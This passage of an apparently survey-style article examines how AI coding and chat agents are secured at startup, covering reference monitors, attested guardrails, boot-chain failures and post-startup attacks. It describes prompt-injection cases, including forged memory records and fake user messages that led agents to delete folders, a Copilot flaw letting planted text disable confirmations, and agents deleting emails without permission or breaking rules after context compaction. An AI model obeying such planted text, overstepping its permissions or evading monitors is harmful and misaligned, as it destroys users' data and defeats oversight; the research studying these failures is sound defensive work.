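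Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that is identical except that its model never obeys untrusted text. An agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks only what the reference agent would also leak. The central theorem shows that an agent meets this standard if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read. The proofs run to about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each logical step.

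The lock also stops the plan from using those tools. An agent that has to answer the email could no longer do so, and this isn't a failure under the security standard, because the reference agent is under the same lock.

The theorem covers planted instructions that each cause a single tool call. It excludes agents whose model chooses every call, as is usually the case with coding agents, so it doesn't prove anything about Claude Code or Codex. The reasoning about order still seems to apply to them. An AGENTS.md file from a stranger's repository is untrusted text, like the email, so a harness would need to restrict the agent's tools before loading the file.

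### Where the monitor gets its rules

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, the classifier reads the same CLAUDE.md content as the agent, so a team can write "never force push" once and both models will receive it. But a bad edit to CLAUDE.md also reaches both the agent and its monitor.

Anthropic is stricter about the classifier's own settings. Claude Code accepts them from the user's and the administrator's settings but ignores them in the project's folder, because a repository could otherwise supply rules that allow its own actions. Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the administrator's settings for actions that must never happen. Claude Code applies that rule before it runs the classifier, and only the administrator can override it.

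The agent must also be unable to change a monitor's settings after startup. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) analyses CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode. Copilot asked the user to confirm terminal commands, but it could edit project files without asking, including a settings file that could turn the confirmations off. An attacker could therefore plant an instruction that made Copilot turn them off and then run a command. Dongol proves that the attack fails in a model of the system if the agent can't write to the settings. VS Code has since made a similar change and now asks the user before the agent edits those files.

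### Anderson's three criteria

The US Air Force faced a related problem in 1972, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A panel of experts had to assume that some of those users were malicious and could run their own programs. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism that does this has to meet the three criteria that Li and colleagues later applied to agents: it must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Any programs that can skip the check become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards.

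Anderson applied the criteria to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but this check was off while GCOS III was working for the program. That made GCOS III part of the security mechanism. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

A rule in an agent's prompt, such as "never open the payroll file", fails all three criteria. It depends on a neural network that may not follow it, that injected text can mislead, and that nobody can analyse completely. The rule can also disappear by accident. Li and colleagues cite research in which agents lost standing rules when the harness condensed a long context.

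A monitor outside the model can meet the criteria, but isn't guaranteed to. A check inside one tool does not cover the others, as the tests on Gemini CLI's file tool showed. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor where all of the agent's input and output crosses the host machine. This monitor can also hold an action and decide later if it isn't yet clear whether the user authorised it. *Tether* (2026) addresses verification with a monitor for agents that work through a terminal. Its policy is written in the proof language Lean and compiles directly into the running monitor, so developers don't have to rewrite the verified policy in another language.

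Many products use a language model as the monitor, which makes the monitor hard to verify for the same reason as the agent. Li and colleagues simulated five kinds of failure, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection, in the monitors of Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both monitors blocked the action every time, which is the safe response. But both also read text that the agent controls, and Codex CLI keeps its monitor's verdict in a file that the agent can write to. Li and colleagues did not test whether an agent could use either of these to get a harmful action approved.

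### Proving that a guardrail ran

A customer of someone else's agent can't check any of this directly. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, consider a developer who offers an agent online and promises that it uses a particular guardrail, a monitor that looks for unsafe or false content. The developer could leave the guardrail out or weaken it. Publishing the whole agent would settle the matter, but its prompts may be trade secrets. Their system therefore keeps the agent private and attests only the guardrail and the software around it, all of which is open source:

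1. The developer puts the guardrail and its settings inside a program called the wrapper, which handles all of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls.
2. The wrapper starts in a TEE, which records the wrapper's hash.
3. The wrapper loads the private agent, which the TEE does not measure.
4. A user sends a request, and the agent produces a response under the guardrail.
5. The wrapper hashes the request and the response together. The TEE signs a report that contains this hash and the hash of the wrapper.
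6. The user works out the wrapper's hash from its public code and compares it with the report. The user also checks the signature and hashes the request and response again.

If everything matches, the public wrapper handled this response. Its code, which anyone can read, applies the guardrail, so the guardrail must have run. The order of steps 2 and 3 also shows that the guardrail was in place before the agent's private instructions loaded. Omega measures its trusted monitor first for the same reason. But the report contains nothing about the private instructions, so the user still doesn't know what the agent loaded.

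### The OpenClaw demonstration

Jin, Duan and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw and ran it on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE. When the enclave starts, a script isolates it from the network, sets up the guardrail and starts OpenClaw. The agent can reach a language model only through a relay inside the enclave, which applies the guardrail.

They then connected the agent to the messaging service Telegram. In a sample conversation, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token. The agent advises against it and adds a short summary of the attestation, including the claim that the TEE has been verified. Any chatbot could write that claim. The evidence is in the signed report, which the user can request with a special command and check with separate software.

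In this version, the report covers the response but not the user's question. That makes little difference here because the answer repeats the important details, but a signed response of just "yes" would not show which question it answered.

The models also ran outside the enclave. The agent used GPT-5.1, and the guardrail for unsafe content sent its text to Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, through an outside service. The attested code shows which service the wrapper called but not which model replied, so users have to decide whether to trust that service.

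The researchers tested the user's checks by changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the signed report, or the response. The checks detected all 210 changes, as they should if the hashes and signatures work properly.

The table shows average times with the content guardrail and with Loki, a tool that looks up an answer's factual claims on the web.

| Task | Ordinary server | Inside the TEE | Increase |
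|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 30% |
| Response in the same test | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 seconds | 20.4 seconds | 28% |
| Response in the same test | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds | 25% |

Producing the signed report takes another 0.1 seconds, and checking it takes about 0.005 seconds. The times varied a lot between requests, so the percentages are approximate. The paper gives an average increase of 34%, but these four figures average about 30%. Either increase would be tolerable in a chat, where the fact check itself causes a much longer wait.

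The server cost rises more steeply, from $0.0104 to $0.192 an hour, or about $7 to $138 for a 30-day month, because the enclave has to keep its whole software system in memory and so needs a larger machine. That is still cheap for a company, but a hobbyist who runs a free chatbot might not pay it.

### What the guardrail missed

The proof shows that the guardrail's code ran, not that the guardrail judged the response correctly. On a set of real chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.54 and a precision of 0.59 for unsafe content. At those rates, for every 100 unsafe items, it would miss 46 and raise about 38 false alarms. An unsafe response that the guardrail wrongly passed would come with a valid proof, just as a safe one would.

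Loki did better, catching 81% of the false claims. Of the claims it flagged, 71% were false. It also wrongly flagged 39% of the true claims.

These error rates apply only when nobody is trying to fool the guardrail. A dishonest developer can study the public code and design an agent that gets harmful answers past it. Jin, Duan and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the proof as a guarantee of safety. They suggest that users insist on guardrails that researchers have tested thoroughly, since few users could judge a guardrail from its code.

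*Attestation is All You Need* avoids part of this problem by attesting the agent's observed actions. Its system, AEGIS, also looks for suspicious patterns across several agents on the same cluster. This evidence suits agents whose jobs have clear limits, but it would be harder to use for a chatbot that gives financial advice, where the content of an answer may cause the harm.

The proof also depends on the wrapper keeping the agent under control. The TEE never measures the private agent, so if the agent could run its own commands inside the enclave, it might interfere with the guardrail without changing the wrapper's recorded hash. Jin, Duan and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only prompts, not executable code, from the developer. This would rule out privately supplied skills that contain programs, unless the developer made those programs part of the public wrapper.

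Even then, the wrapper would be hard to verify by Anderson's standard. Besides the guardrail, the enclave contains a small Linux kernel, Python, Node.js and other libraries. A user can confirm that every byte matches the public version, but a flaw anywhere in that software could let the agent escape the guardrail, and nobody can analyse all of it.

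## How have boot-time chains of trust failed on ordinary computers?

Omega, ElephantAgent and Apple's Private Cloud Compute all build on ordinary computers' boot and attestation methods, which have a long public record of failures. In nearly every case the cryptography worked. The signature was valid or the digest matched, but an attacker could still control the machine.

### A first measurement that malware could forge

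A PC's chain of trust starts with firmware that nothing earlier has checked. *BIOS Chronomancy*, a 2013 paper by Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues at MITRE, showed what can happen when someone can rewrite that firmware. The researchers tested a Dell Latitude E6400 laptop whose startup firmware, the BIOS, contained the code that took the first measurement.

A 51-byte change to the BIOS's measurement code made it send the TPM the digest of a clean BIOS, whatever the BIOS contained. The TPM recorded that digest, so its registers matched those of a clean boot. A second test program survived attempts to overwrite the infected firmware with a clean copy, the obvious way to repair such a machine.

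The demonstration used one laptop model, but Butterworth and colleagues expected the attack to work on many others because every root of trust they had seen was in firmware that could be changed.

They addressed this by timing the check. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, malware that imitates a clean BIOS takes longer than a clean BIOS would, and the delay reveals it. The researchers added the timed check to a manufacturer's BIOS, where it detected both test programs. Write-protecting the first code that runs, as Osborn and Challener recommended, is simpler because it prevents changes to that code.

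Claude Code had the same kind of flaw. It read the permission mode from a project's own settings before deciding whether to show the trust prompt.

### Signed programs that read unsigned files

GRUB2 is the bootloader on most Linux systems. Under Secure Boot, the PC industry's standard for verifying boot software, the machine runs GRUB2 only after checking its signature. GRUB2 then reads its settings from a text file that is usually unsigned.

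*There's a Hole in the Boot* (2020), from the security company Eclypsium, disclosed BootHole, a flaw in how the GRUB2 bootloader read its configuration file. When an entry was too long, GRUB2 printed an error message but carried on, and the excess text overwrote other data in memory. Someone who edited the file could therefore run their own code before the operating system started. Secure Boot didn't prevent this because the signed GRUB2 program hadn't changed.

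The attacker needs administrator rights to edit the file, but Secure Boot is meant to stop even an administrator from placing unauthorised code beneath the operating system, where it can persist and evade detection. The flaw's severity rating was 8.2 out of 10.

Almost every signed version of GRUB2 had the flaw. Eclypsium found one exception, from a vendor of bootable tools that had added its own signature check for the settings file. Windows computers that had never run Linux were exposed too, because most PCs accept bootloaders that Microsoft has approved for other companies. An attacker could install a vulnerable copy of GRUB2 on one of these computers, and the firmware would run it.

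In December 2023, the security company Binarly disclosed LogoFAIL, a similar problem with the logo images that PCs show at startup. Many PC makers let customers replace the logo. The firmware didn't check a signature on the image, and the code that read it had flaws that an attacker could exploit with a malformed image. That code came from the three main suppliers of PC firmware, AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, so the flaws affected hundreds of models from many manufacturers. The suppliers fixed their code, but each manufacturer had to release updates for its own machines.

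Coding agents repeated this pattern when they ran the genuine Git program on a repository whose settings told Git to run a command.

### Signed versions that nobody had revoked

Old copies of GRUB2 were still dangerous after a new version came out, because their signatures remained valid. Secure Boot handles this with two lists in the firmware, one of keys and digests the machine accepts and one of those it must refuse even if the signature is valid. Revoking a bootloader means adding its digest, or the key that signed it, to the second list.

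Revocation can also stop an uncompromised machine from starting. Eclypsium describes a flaw that became public in April 2019 in a rescue disk from the security company Kaspersky. In February 2020, more than six months after a fixed version was available, Microsoft released an update that revoked the disk's bootloader. The update caused errors on machines from several manufacturers and left some unusable, and Microsoft withdrew it.

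Repairing BootHole therefore involved around 100 people from 18 companies, according to *An inside look at CVE-2020-10713, a.k.a. the GRUB2 "BootHole"* by Kiper, Burmashev and colleagues. *BootHole* (2020), an advisory from the Linux distribution Ubuntu, dates Eclypsium's first report to 7 April and the public disclosure to 29 July. Reviewers used part of that time to look for similar flaws, because nobody wanted to repeat the exercise six months later. Ubuntu's advisory lists eight flaws in total.

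Ubuntu signed its fixed bootloaders with a new key and planned to revoke the 2012 key that had signed the vulnerable ones. Revoking the key avoided listing every old version separately, but it also blocked anything else signed with that key. Anyone with two operating systems on one computer had to update both before installing the revocation, because either system could deliver a revocation list that stopped the other from starting. Before any revocation, some users reported that their machines wouldn't boot with the new bootloaders, and Ubuntu issued further updates two days later.

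Criminals exploited slow revocation with BlackLotus, a malicious program that starts before Windows. The security company ESET reported in March 2023 that BlackLotus could bypass Secure Boot on a fully updated Windows 11 computer. It used an old Windows boot file with a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. The firmware still accepted the old file because Microsoft had not yet revoked it. Microsoft released a further fix in May 2023 but left the revocations switched off at first, because they would also have blocked older recovery disks and installation media.

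In January 2025, ESET disclosed that Microsoft had signed a boot program, used in seven vendors' recovery products, that could load unsigned code. Microsoft revoked it the same month. In June, Binarly reported a signed firmware tool that trusted data an attacker could alter. Microsoft found the same problem in 13 related programs and revoked all 14. An attacker could use these programs even on computers whose owners had never installed them, by supplying a copy with its valid signature.

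The rollback in the ElephantAgent tests worked for the same reason, because the old AGENTS.md that approved Reviewer-A was genuine.

### A test key in finished products

On a PC, a *key exchange key* authorises changes to the two lists, and a *platform key*, which normally belongs to the computer's manufacturer, authorises changes to the key exchange key. Anyone who has the private half of the platform key can therefore replace the key exchange key with their own and use it to add their software to the accepted list.

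In July 2024, Binarly disclosed that hundreds of computer models had shipped with test platform keys from AMI, a firmware supplier. Binarly called the problem PKfail. AMI had included the keys for development and labelled them "DO NOT TRUST", expecting manufacturers to replace them with their own. Several large manufacturers left them in firmware released between 2012 and 2024. The private half of one key had leaked online.

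Secure Boot on these machines checked signatures correctly, and the settings showed that it was on. But anyone who had found the leaked key had the final say over what counted as approved. Operating system updates couldn't fully fix this, so owners had to install new firmware or replace the platform key themselves.

Codex's hook review has a similar weakness, since a program running under the user's account can write the approval hashes itself.

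### Certificates that reached their expiry date

Keys can also cause trouble when their certificates expire. Microsoft issued the certificates behind Secure Boot in 2011, and Space Daily's *In 2011, Microsoft signed the Secure Boot certificates* (2026) reports that they were due to expire in stages after 15 years. The certificate for Microsoft's key exchange key was due to expire first, on 24 June 2026.

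A PC still starts after its certificate expires. But without the replacement certificate, it can't verify changes that Microsoft authorises with its new key, so it stops receiving revocations. It continues to accept the old boot programs it already trusts, including any later found to be dangerous.

The certificate replacement was still causing work months afterwards. At the end of October, WindowsForum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026) explained how to see whether a machine had the new certificates, and advised readers to check the manufacturer's firmware guidance before changing anything. In November, *Revoking P16 CA-2011 Breaks Secure Boot Stalemate* (Tittel, 2026) described one computer that got past an impasse only after the old certificate was revoked, and that still couldn't pass the last test in a checking tool. We can't tell from this one case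 how many other computers missed the update. Their owners may not know they missed it, because the machines seem to work normally.

According to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026), a separate set of certificates, which PCs use to confirm that they have reached a genuine update server, will expire in May and June 2027. Monthly updates will replace them on most devices, but an administrator will need to act on some versions of Windows.

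An agent harness built to Metere's design could fall behind in a similar way, because it can't drop a revoked signer until it restarts.

### Attestation keys that researchers extracted from TEEs

A TEE keeps its memory private by encrypting it. In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that defeated this protection with a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory modules. The equipment cost about $50 to $1,000.

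| Attack | Memory type | TEEs affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | The machine's attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory on Intel, and a false clean measurement on AMD |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Attestation keys on Intel, and other signing keys on AMD |

Two of the attacks worked because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way. Someone watching the traffic can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets.

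Anyone who holds a stolen attestation key can sign a report stating that approved software is running in a genuine TEE when it is running on an unprotected computer. A verifier that accepts any genuine Intel chip will accept the report. TEE.fail also showed that forged reports could undermine the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs, which AI services use to run their models.

Intel and AMD responded that attacks requiring physical access to the hardware are outside these products' threat model. That limit is reasonable for a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider and mainly fears remote attackers or other customers. It is much less reassuring when the operator is the suspect, because the operator usually owns the machine or can get someone to open it. Nobody knows how many servers have been tampered with this way, and a software update can't add protection that the memory hardware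 lacks. A cautious verifier can still check who controls the building and accept only machines it can trace to that building.

The released *ATI* package has the same problem, and an attacker needs no special equipment to exploit it, because a compromised host could sign a false report about its own agent.

### The December 2026 warning about cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased models had separately led each company to flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws are mathematical, so they have always existed and correcting a program can't remove them. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, but they said the findings aren't an immediate threat to the public.

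The US government had already issued a warning on 2 December. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several methods, including some that companies widely use to sign software. The NSA's guidance didn't describe those methods as broken, and none is currently approved for these networks anyway, so the list can't be taken to identify the algorithms that the AI companies had weakened. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported the next day that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. In their statement, the companies have since confirmed that the weaknesses are real, but not how far anyone could exploit them.

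It is unclear from the statement whether the findings affect signatures. They might concern only methods for encrypting messages or agreeing on secret keys. If they do affect a signature algorithm, in the worst case an attacker could work out a private key from the public one and use it to sign a bootloader, a skill or an attestation report. No verifier could distinguish the forgery from the real thing. Revoking the key wouldn't be enough, because a new key for the same algorithm would have the same weakness.

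A hash pin might survive such a break, because an attacker would still need to find a different file with the same digest. But a harness that downloads its pins in a signed list would depend on the signature again.

The timing also differs for signatures and encryption. Matishak and Martin quote the NSA as saying that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. A forged signature can't change a boot that has already happened, so replacing the signature algorithm before a practical attack exists is enough to protect future boots. Signatures kept as evidence are harder to protect. If a company stores Omega's report on an agent's answer for ten years, an auditor will need some other proof that the report existed before anyone could forge it.

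Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to newer, *post-quantum* algorithms, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, in the first half of 2027. The December findings don't affect the versions that the US standards body NIST has approved. Earlier that week, however, Anthropic had published separate research on two of those standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. It found no practical break, but Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported in July that an AI model helped to significantly weaken HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, though no production system was affected.

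The new algorithms are still the better choice, but a buyer shouldn't assume they will last for the life of a machine. Otto reports that, in its advice, the NSA considers being able to replace an algorithm as important as the algorithm's strength. Replacing one is difficult in a root of trust. Write-protecting the first code keeps malware out, but if that code can verify only one kind of signature, the owner may have to replace the hardware to use another kind.

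Among the agent designs, *A2AS* offers a small case of weak cryptography. The hashes in its examples are only eight digits long, so an ordinary computer could find a second text with the same hash.

### Why a single mechanism is not enough

Many of these failures happened in parts of the system that the check didn't cover. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) explains why and tests a way to combine several checks.

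Some attestation mechanisms are shallow because each covers only a few kinds of evidence. A tool that looks for malware among ordinary programs, for instance, can miss a rootkit, which is malware that alters the kernel and hides itself. Other mechanisms are untimely because they record only the state at boot and miss later attacks. A mechanism that tries to cover everything can be fragile if it reduces the whole system to one number, because each small update changes the number and the verifier can't tell why.

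*ATI*'s check was untimely in this sense, since it measured an agent only once, when a request first entered the group.

Thomas and colleagues built their example around a computer that passes email from a restricted network to a more open one. Four programs receive each message, rewrite parts of it, decide whether it may leave and send it on. Two of them follow configuration files, so an attacker could leak messages by changing a file without touching the program. The researchers protected the system in stages:

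1. Measured boot covers everything from the firmware up to the kernel and its security policies.
2. Those policies limit which programs can run, which files each can read or change, and how messages pass between them. Even an attacker with full administrator rights can't override the policies without corrupting the kernel.
3. A fresh process handles each message at every stage and then exits. If a malicious message corrupts one process, the next message doesn't go through it.
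4. The kernel can't restart for every message, so a tool called LKIM examines it again while it is running. The system does this before measuring the programs above it, because a corrupted kernel could falsify their results.
5. The TPM holds the key that signs the evidence and uses it only if the boot registers contain the approved values. A machine that started with different policies can't produce a valid signature.

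The whole arrangement slowed the system by about 1.3%. It also ties the signing key to one approved configuration, so an operator who changes the configuration has to retire the old key and set up a new one.

The design's stated threat model includes attackers who log in as an administrator, restart the machine with other software, or corrupt the kernel and later restore it. It assumes that nobody can time a very fast attack to fall between the kernel check and the sensitive operation that follows, and that no rootkit targets the attestation system specifically. LKIM gets its information from the kernel it is examining, so a rootkit written with LKIM in mind could feed it false answers. Running LKIM in a separate virtual machine would remove that weakness, and the researchers recommend this for a future version.

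Boot-time chains of trust assume that nobody has altered the hardware or the firmware that starts the boot. An attacker who could rewrite that firmware, as Butterworth and colleagues did in 2013, could send the TPM the digest of unaltered firmware and make the layers above the firmware look sound.

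## What can go wrong when everything loaded at startup has been verified?

If nobody has tampered with the hardware, every digest and signature is valid, the memory is the latest version and the monitor started first, then the agent has loaded exactly what its operator approved. These checks don't establish how the model will respond to the approved text, what else it will read after startup, or whether approving that text was a good decision.

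### The same words can have different effects

A digest doesn't prove what a program or a sentence in an agent's memory will do. GRUB2's signature was valid the whole time its code contained the BootHole vulnerability. But engineers can test a program and expect the same bytes and inputs to give the same result on another machine, because a processor carries out the same instructions the same way every time. They can't do this with a sentence in memory, because its effect depends on the model, the rest of the context and the user's request. Even repeated runs of the same input can differ, as in the experiment that *DiFR* cites.

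Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, measured how much a short memory can change with everything else held constant. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, a search tool returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. The agent had either no memory or one of nine short notes about the user, with no instructions on how to use the note. Hagar ran every combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials.

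A note that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. A note that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the content of the note mattered. Some of this effect is an intended result of memory, since a user who likes a publisher may be glad to see it cited.

Another note, which is harder to defend, recorded that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. On average, it made the models 6.3 percentage points more likely to cite the misleading article, but Claude Opus 5.5 went from citing it in 24% of answers to 54%, while the three OpenAI models never cited it. A citation puts the article in front of the user even if the answer doesn't endorse it. An operator who approved this note for an agent running on GPT-6 Astra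 and later switched to Opus 5.5 could get quite different answers from a memory with the same digest. It would be safer to approve the memory and the model together, and to repeat the tests when either changes.

### Approved instructions that go out of date

A file's effect can also change because of what surrounds it. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the working code used another. For example, the file might tell agents to report messages with Python's print function although the code had moved to a logging system. Claude Code and Codex CLI then added a feature to each project.

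The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI changed working code to suit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project then failed its own tests.

The file would have matched its pinned hash in all of these runs, because only the code had changed. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which developers never modified 73.8% of AI configuration files after adding them. Many of those files may still be correct, but a separate check of 356 public repositories found that 23% had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. A file whose hash hasn't changed in a year may therefore be worth rereading.

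The researchers also added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, saying that existing code takes precedence when it disagrees with the documentation. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and no agent rewrote working code. The project's file was identical in both sets of runs, so a sentence in a different file reversed its effect. A reviewer who approves each file separately could miss an interaction like this.

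The sentence isn't a general fix, because the file was the outdated source in every test project. If a team started moving to a new convention by updating the file, the same sentence would tend to keep its agents on the old convention.

### The model has to judge who is speaking

Xu and Wu think the agents followed the file because it reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, as a defence against prompt injection. But the harness joins all this text into one stream, so the model has to infer which parts have authority.

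*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested how reliably models do this. Each agent had a tool for deleting files and a memory record telling it to preserve a folder. A forged record in the same memory claimed authority and called for a cleanup. The system prompt told the agent to consult its memory and didn't forbid deletion. Leong tried 50 wordings of the forged record on 29 models, which gave 14,294 valid trials.

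| What counts as a failure | Average across the models |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to delete the protected folder by name | 1.2% |
| It tries to delete that folder or one that contains it | 12.9% |
| It tries to delete anything | 20.2% |

Leong set the strictest rule before collecting the data, and the paper's original August version reported only the figure from that rule. The October revision adds the other two figures. The middle figure is probably the most useful, since deleting a folder normally deletes everything inside it, but Leong chose the rule behind it after seeing the data. The tool was simulated, so no files were lost.

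How often the models obeyed forged records depended heavily on details that an operator might overlook. In a follow-up test, GPT-4.1-mini obeyed them in 28.8% of trials when the conversation ended with a tool result and in 5.2% when it ended with a user's message. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the opposite pattern, obeying in 19.2% of trials after a tool result and 54.8% after a user's message. When Leong told GPT-4.1-mini to examine the record before acting, it called the delete tool in 6 of 150 trials with one set of instructions and in all 150 with another. GPT-5.5 never obeyed a forged record full of official-looking override markers but obeyed one worded as a calm maintenance request in 84% of trials, so an operator who tested only the first version would have concluded that the model was safe.

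Many of these models are no longer current, and Leong found that later releases tended to resist better. This resistance is still a tendency in the model, which software doesn't enforce and the next update can change.

Leong therefore tested a check outside the model. Every legitimate memory record carried a keyed hash, which only someone with a secret key can compute, and the software dropped any record that failed the check. The software rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. The check is deterministic, so this result mainly shows that the software works as designed.

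Checking memory alone doesn't help much if an attacker can put the same text in a tool result, which the check doesn't cover. Leong simulated wider coverage on 37 models by replacing unsigned text in both memory and tool results with a notice that verification had failed. None of 10,245 responses then carried out the planted deletion. Real agents can't apply this rule everywhere, because most web pages and emails carry no signature the harness could accept, and an agent that ignored them all would be of little use.

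### Text that arrives after startup

Most of what an agent reads during a long task arrives after the startup checks have finished. ElephantAgent, for example, recorded a planted instruction as valid state because the text came in through an ordinary tool result.

Models have become better at ignoring obvious attacks of this kind. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) used ten tasks from AgentDojo, a standard prompt-injection test suite. In each task, the agent had to read a record written by another person, such as a bill or a calendar event. AgentDojo's own attack, which is disguised as an important message from the user, didn't work on any model. But when the record contained an instruction from someone other than the user, Claude Sonnet 5 carried it out in 24 of 40 runs.

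A convincing imitation of the user can still fool the model. The harness marks the start of each message with special tokens that other text can't contain. If a web page includes the same characters, the software converts them into ordinary text. A model could therefore always use the tokens to tell a real user's message from a fake one. However, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rely on other clues, such as writing style and anything that looks like a marker.

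One study put a malicious request in a tool result, made it look like a new message from the user, and compared how often models carried it out with how often they did so when the real user asked. Claude Opus 5 complied in 29.7% of cases with the fake user and 28.6% with the real one, a difference within the margin of error. Across six models, the fake user succeeded at least 63% as often as the real one. The tests let the attacker insert any characters, which some software would block. AgentDojo's usual formatting protected Opus 5, but the attack worked again when the tools returned results in another common format.

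Edelman and colleagues tested tool results, not instruction files. An approved instruction file could contain the same kind of imitation, and its digest would still match at every start. An attacker would probably gain less this way, because Claude Code and Codex CLI already deliver instruction files inside a user message. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that Gemini CLI and Qwen Code also put some of their own text in user messages, so even a genuine user label doesn't prove that the user wrote the text.

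Training against one form of imitation doesn't necessarily protect against another. After being trained to resist text in the user's style, the open model Qwen3.5-27B identified the source correctly in every new test of that kind, but it still failed every test with fake markers in its own message format.

They had more success with a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict which role the model has assigned to each piece of text. The harness records the true role, so a mismatch reveals the imitation. On two open models, the probes caught more than 99% of successful imitations without a false alarm. This adds a check on every tool result after startup. But only someone with access to the model's internals can run it, and it can't detect an injection that doesn't pretend to be the user.

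### Rules that disappear from a summary

An agent can also lose verified text. When the context is nearly full, the harness usually has a model summarise the session, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes the summary as a prediction about what the session will need. The summary can easily leave out a rule against doing something, because the agent can carry on without it.

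In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, it received a message that prompted it to continue but didn't authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the user's instruction to wait.

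Rules that pass the same startup check may have very different chances of lasting through the session, depending on how they reach the agent. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company. While the rules were in context, no model broke them, but after one compaction the models broke them in 30% of trials. On a smaller set of models and tasks, Chen delivered the same rules by different routes. The violation rate didn't increase when the rule was in the system message, which the harness kept intact. It rose by 45 percentage points when the rule was in memory and by 50 when it was a standing instruction from the user.

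Chen used very short summaries, which are more likely to lose rules. Allowing 300 words instead of 15 cut violations from 28% to 7%. An attacker can also target the summary. GLM-5.1 broke no rules after an ordinary compaction, but broke them in 22% of trials when a tool result contained instructions to leave them out of the summary.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied longer tasks with more realistic summaries. In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth, although the harness had prompted for a summary that kept the user's constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of about half a rule per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

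Some agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they started. But compaction also loses instructions in ordinary use. In 44 real coding sessions, the next summary omitted 6.2% of users' requirements about what to build and 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that agents can recover the requirements from the project's files, while the instructions about what to leave alone often exist only in the conversation.

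A harness that verified its rules at startup can keep the copy it hashed, restore it after every compaction and check that the digest still matches. Chen tested a similar method, which brought violations back to zero and used about 47 tokens. Rules that the user adds during the session are harder to restore, because something has to recognise them as rules first. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract and store these rules, and it kept more than 90% of them.

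Restoring a rule may not undo everything the summary changed. When Wang and colleagues repeated the user's rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions. At least one of the summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

### When an approved source causes harm

An approved author can be mistaken, dishonest or compromised and still produce a valid signature. A skill whose behaviour nobody has tested can also have a valid signature.

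Leong tested a common failure in which a trusted program collects outside text written by an attacker and signs it. The agent's software also had a permit that allowed deletions in one temporary folder. When the signed text called for a deletion in that folder, the agent carried it out in 31 of 42 trials.

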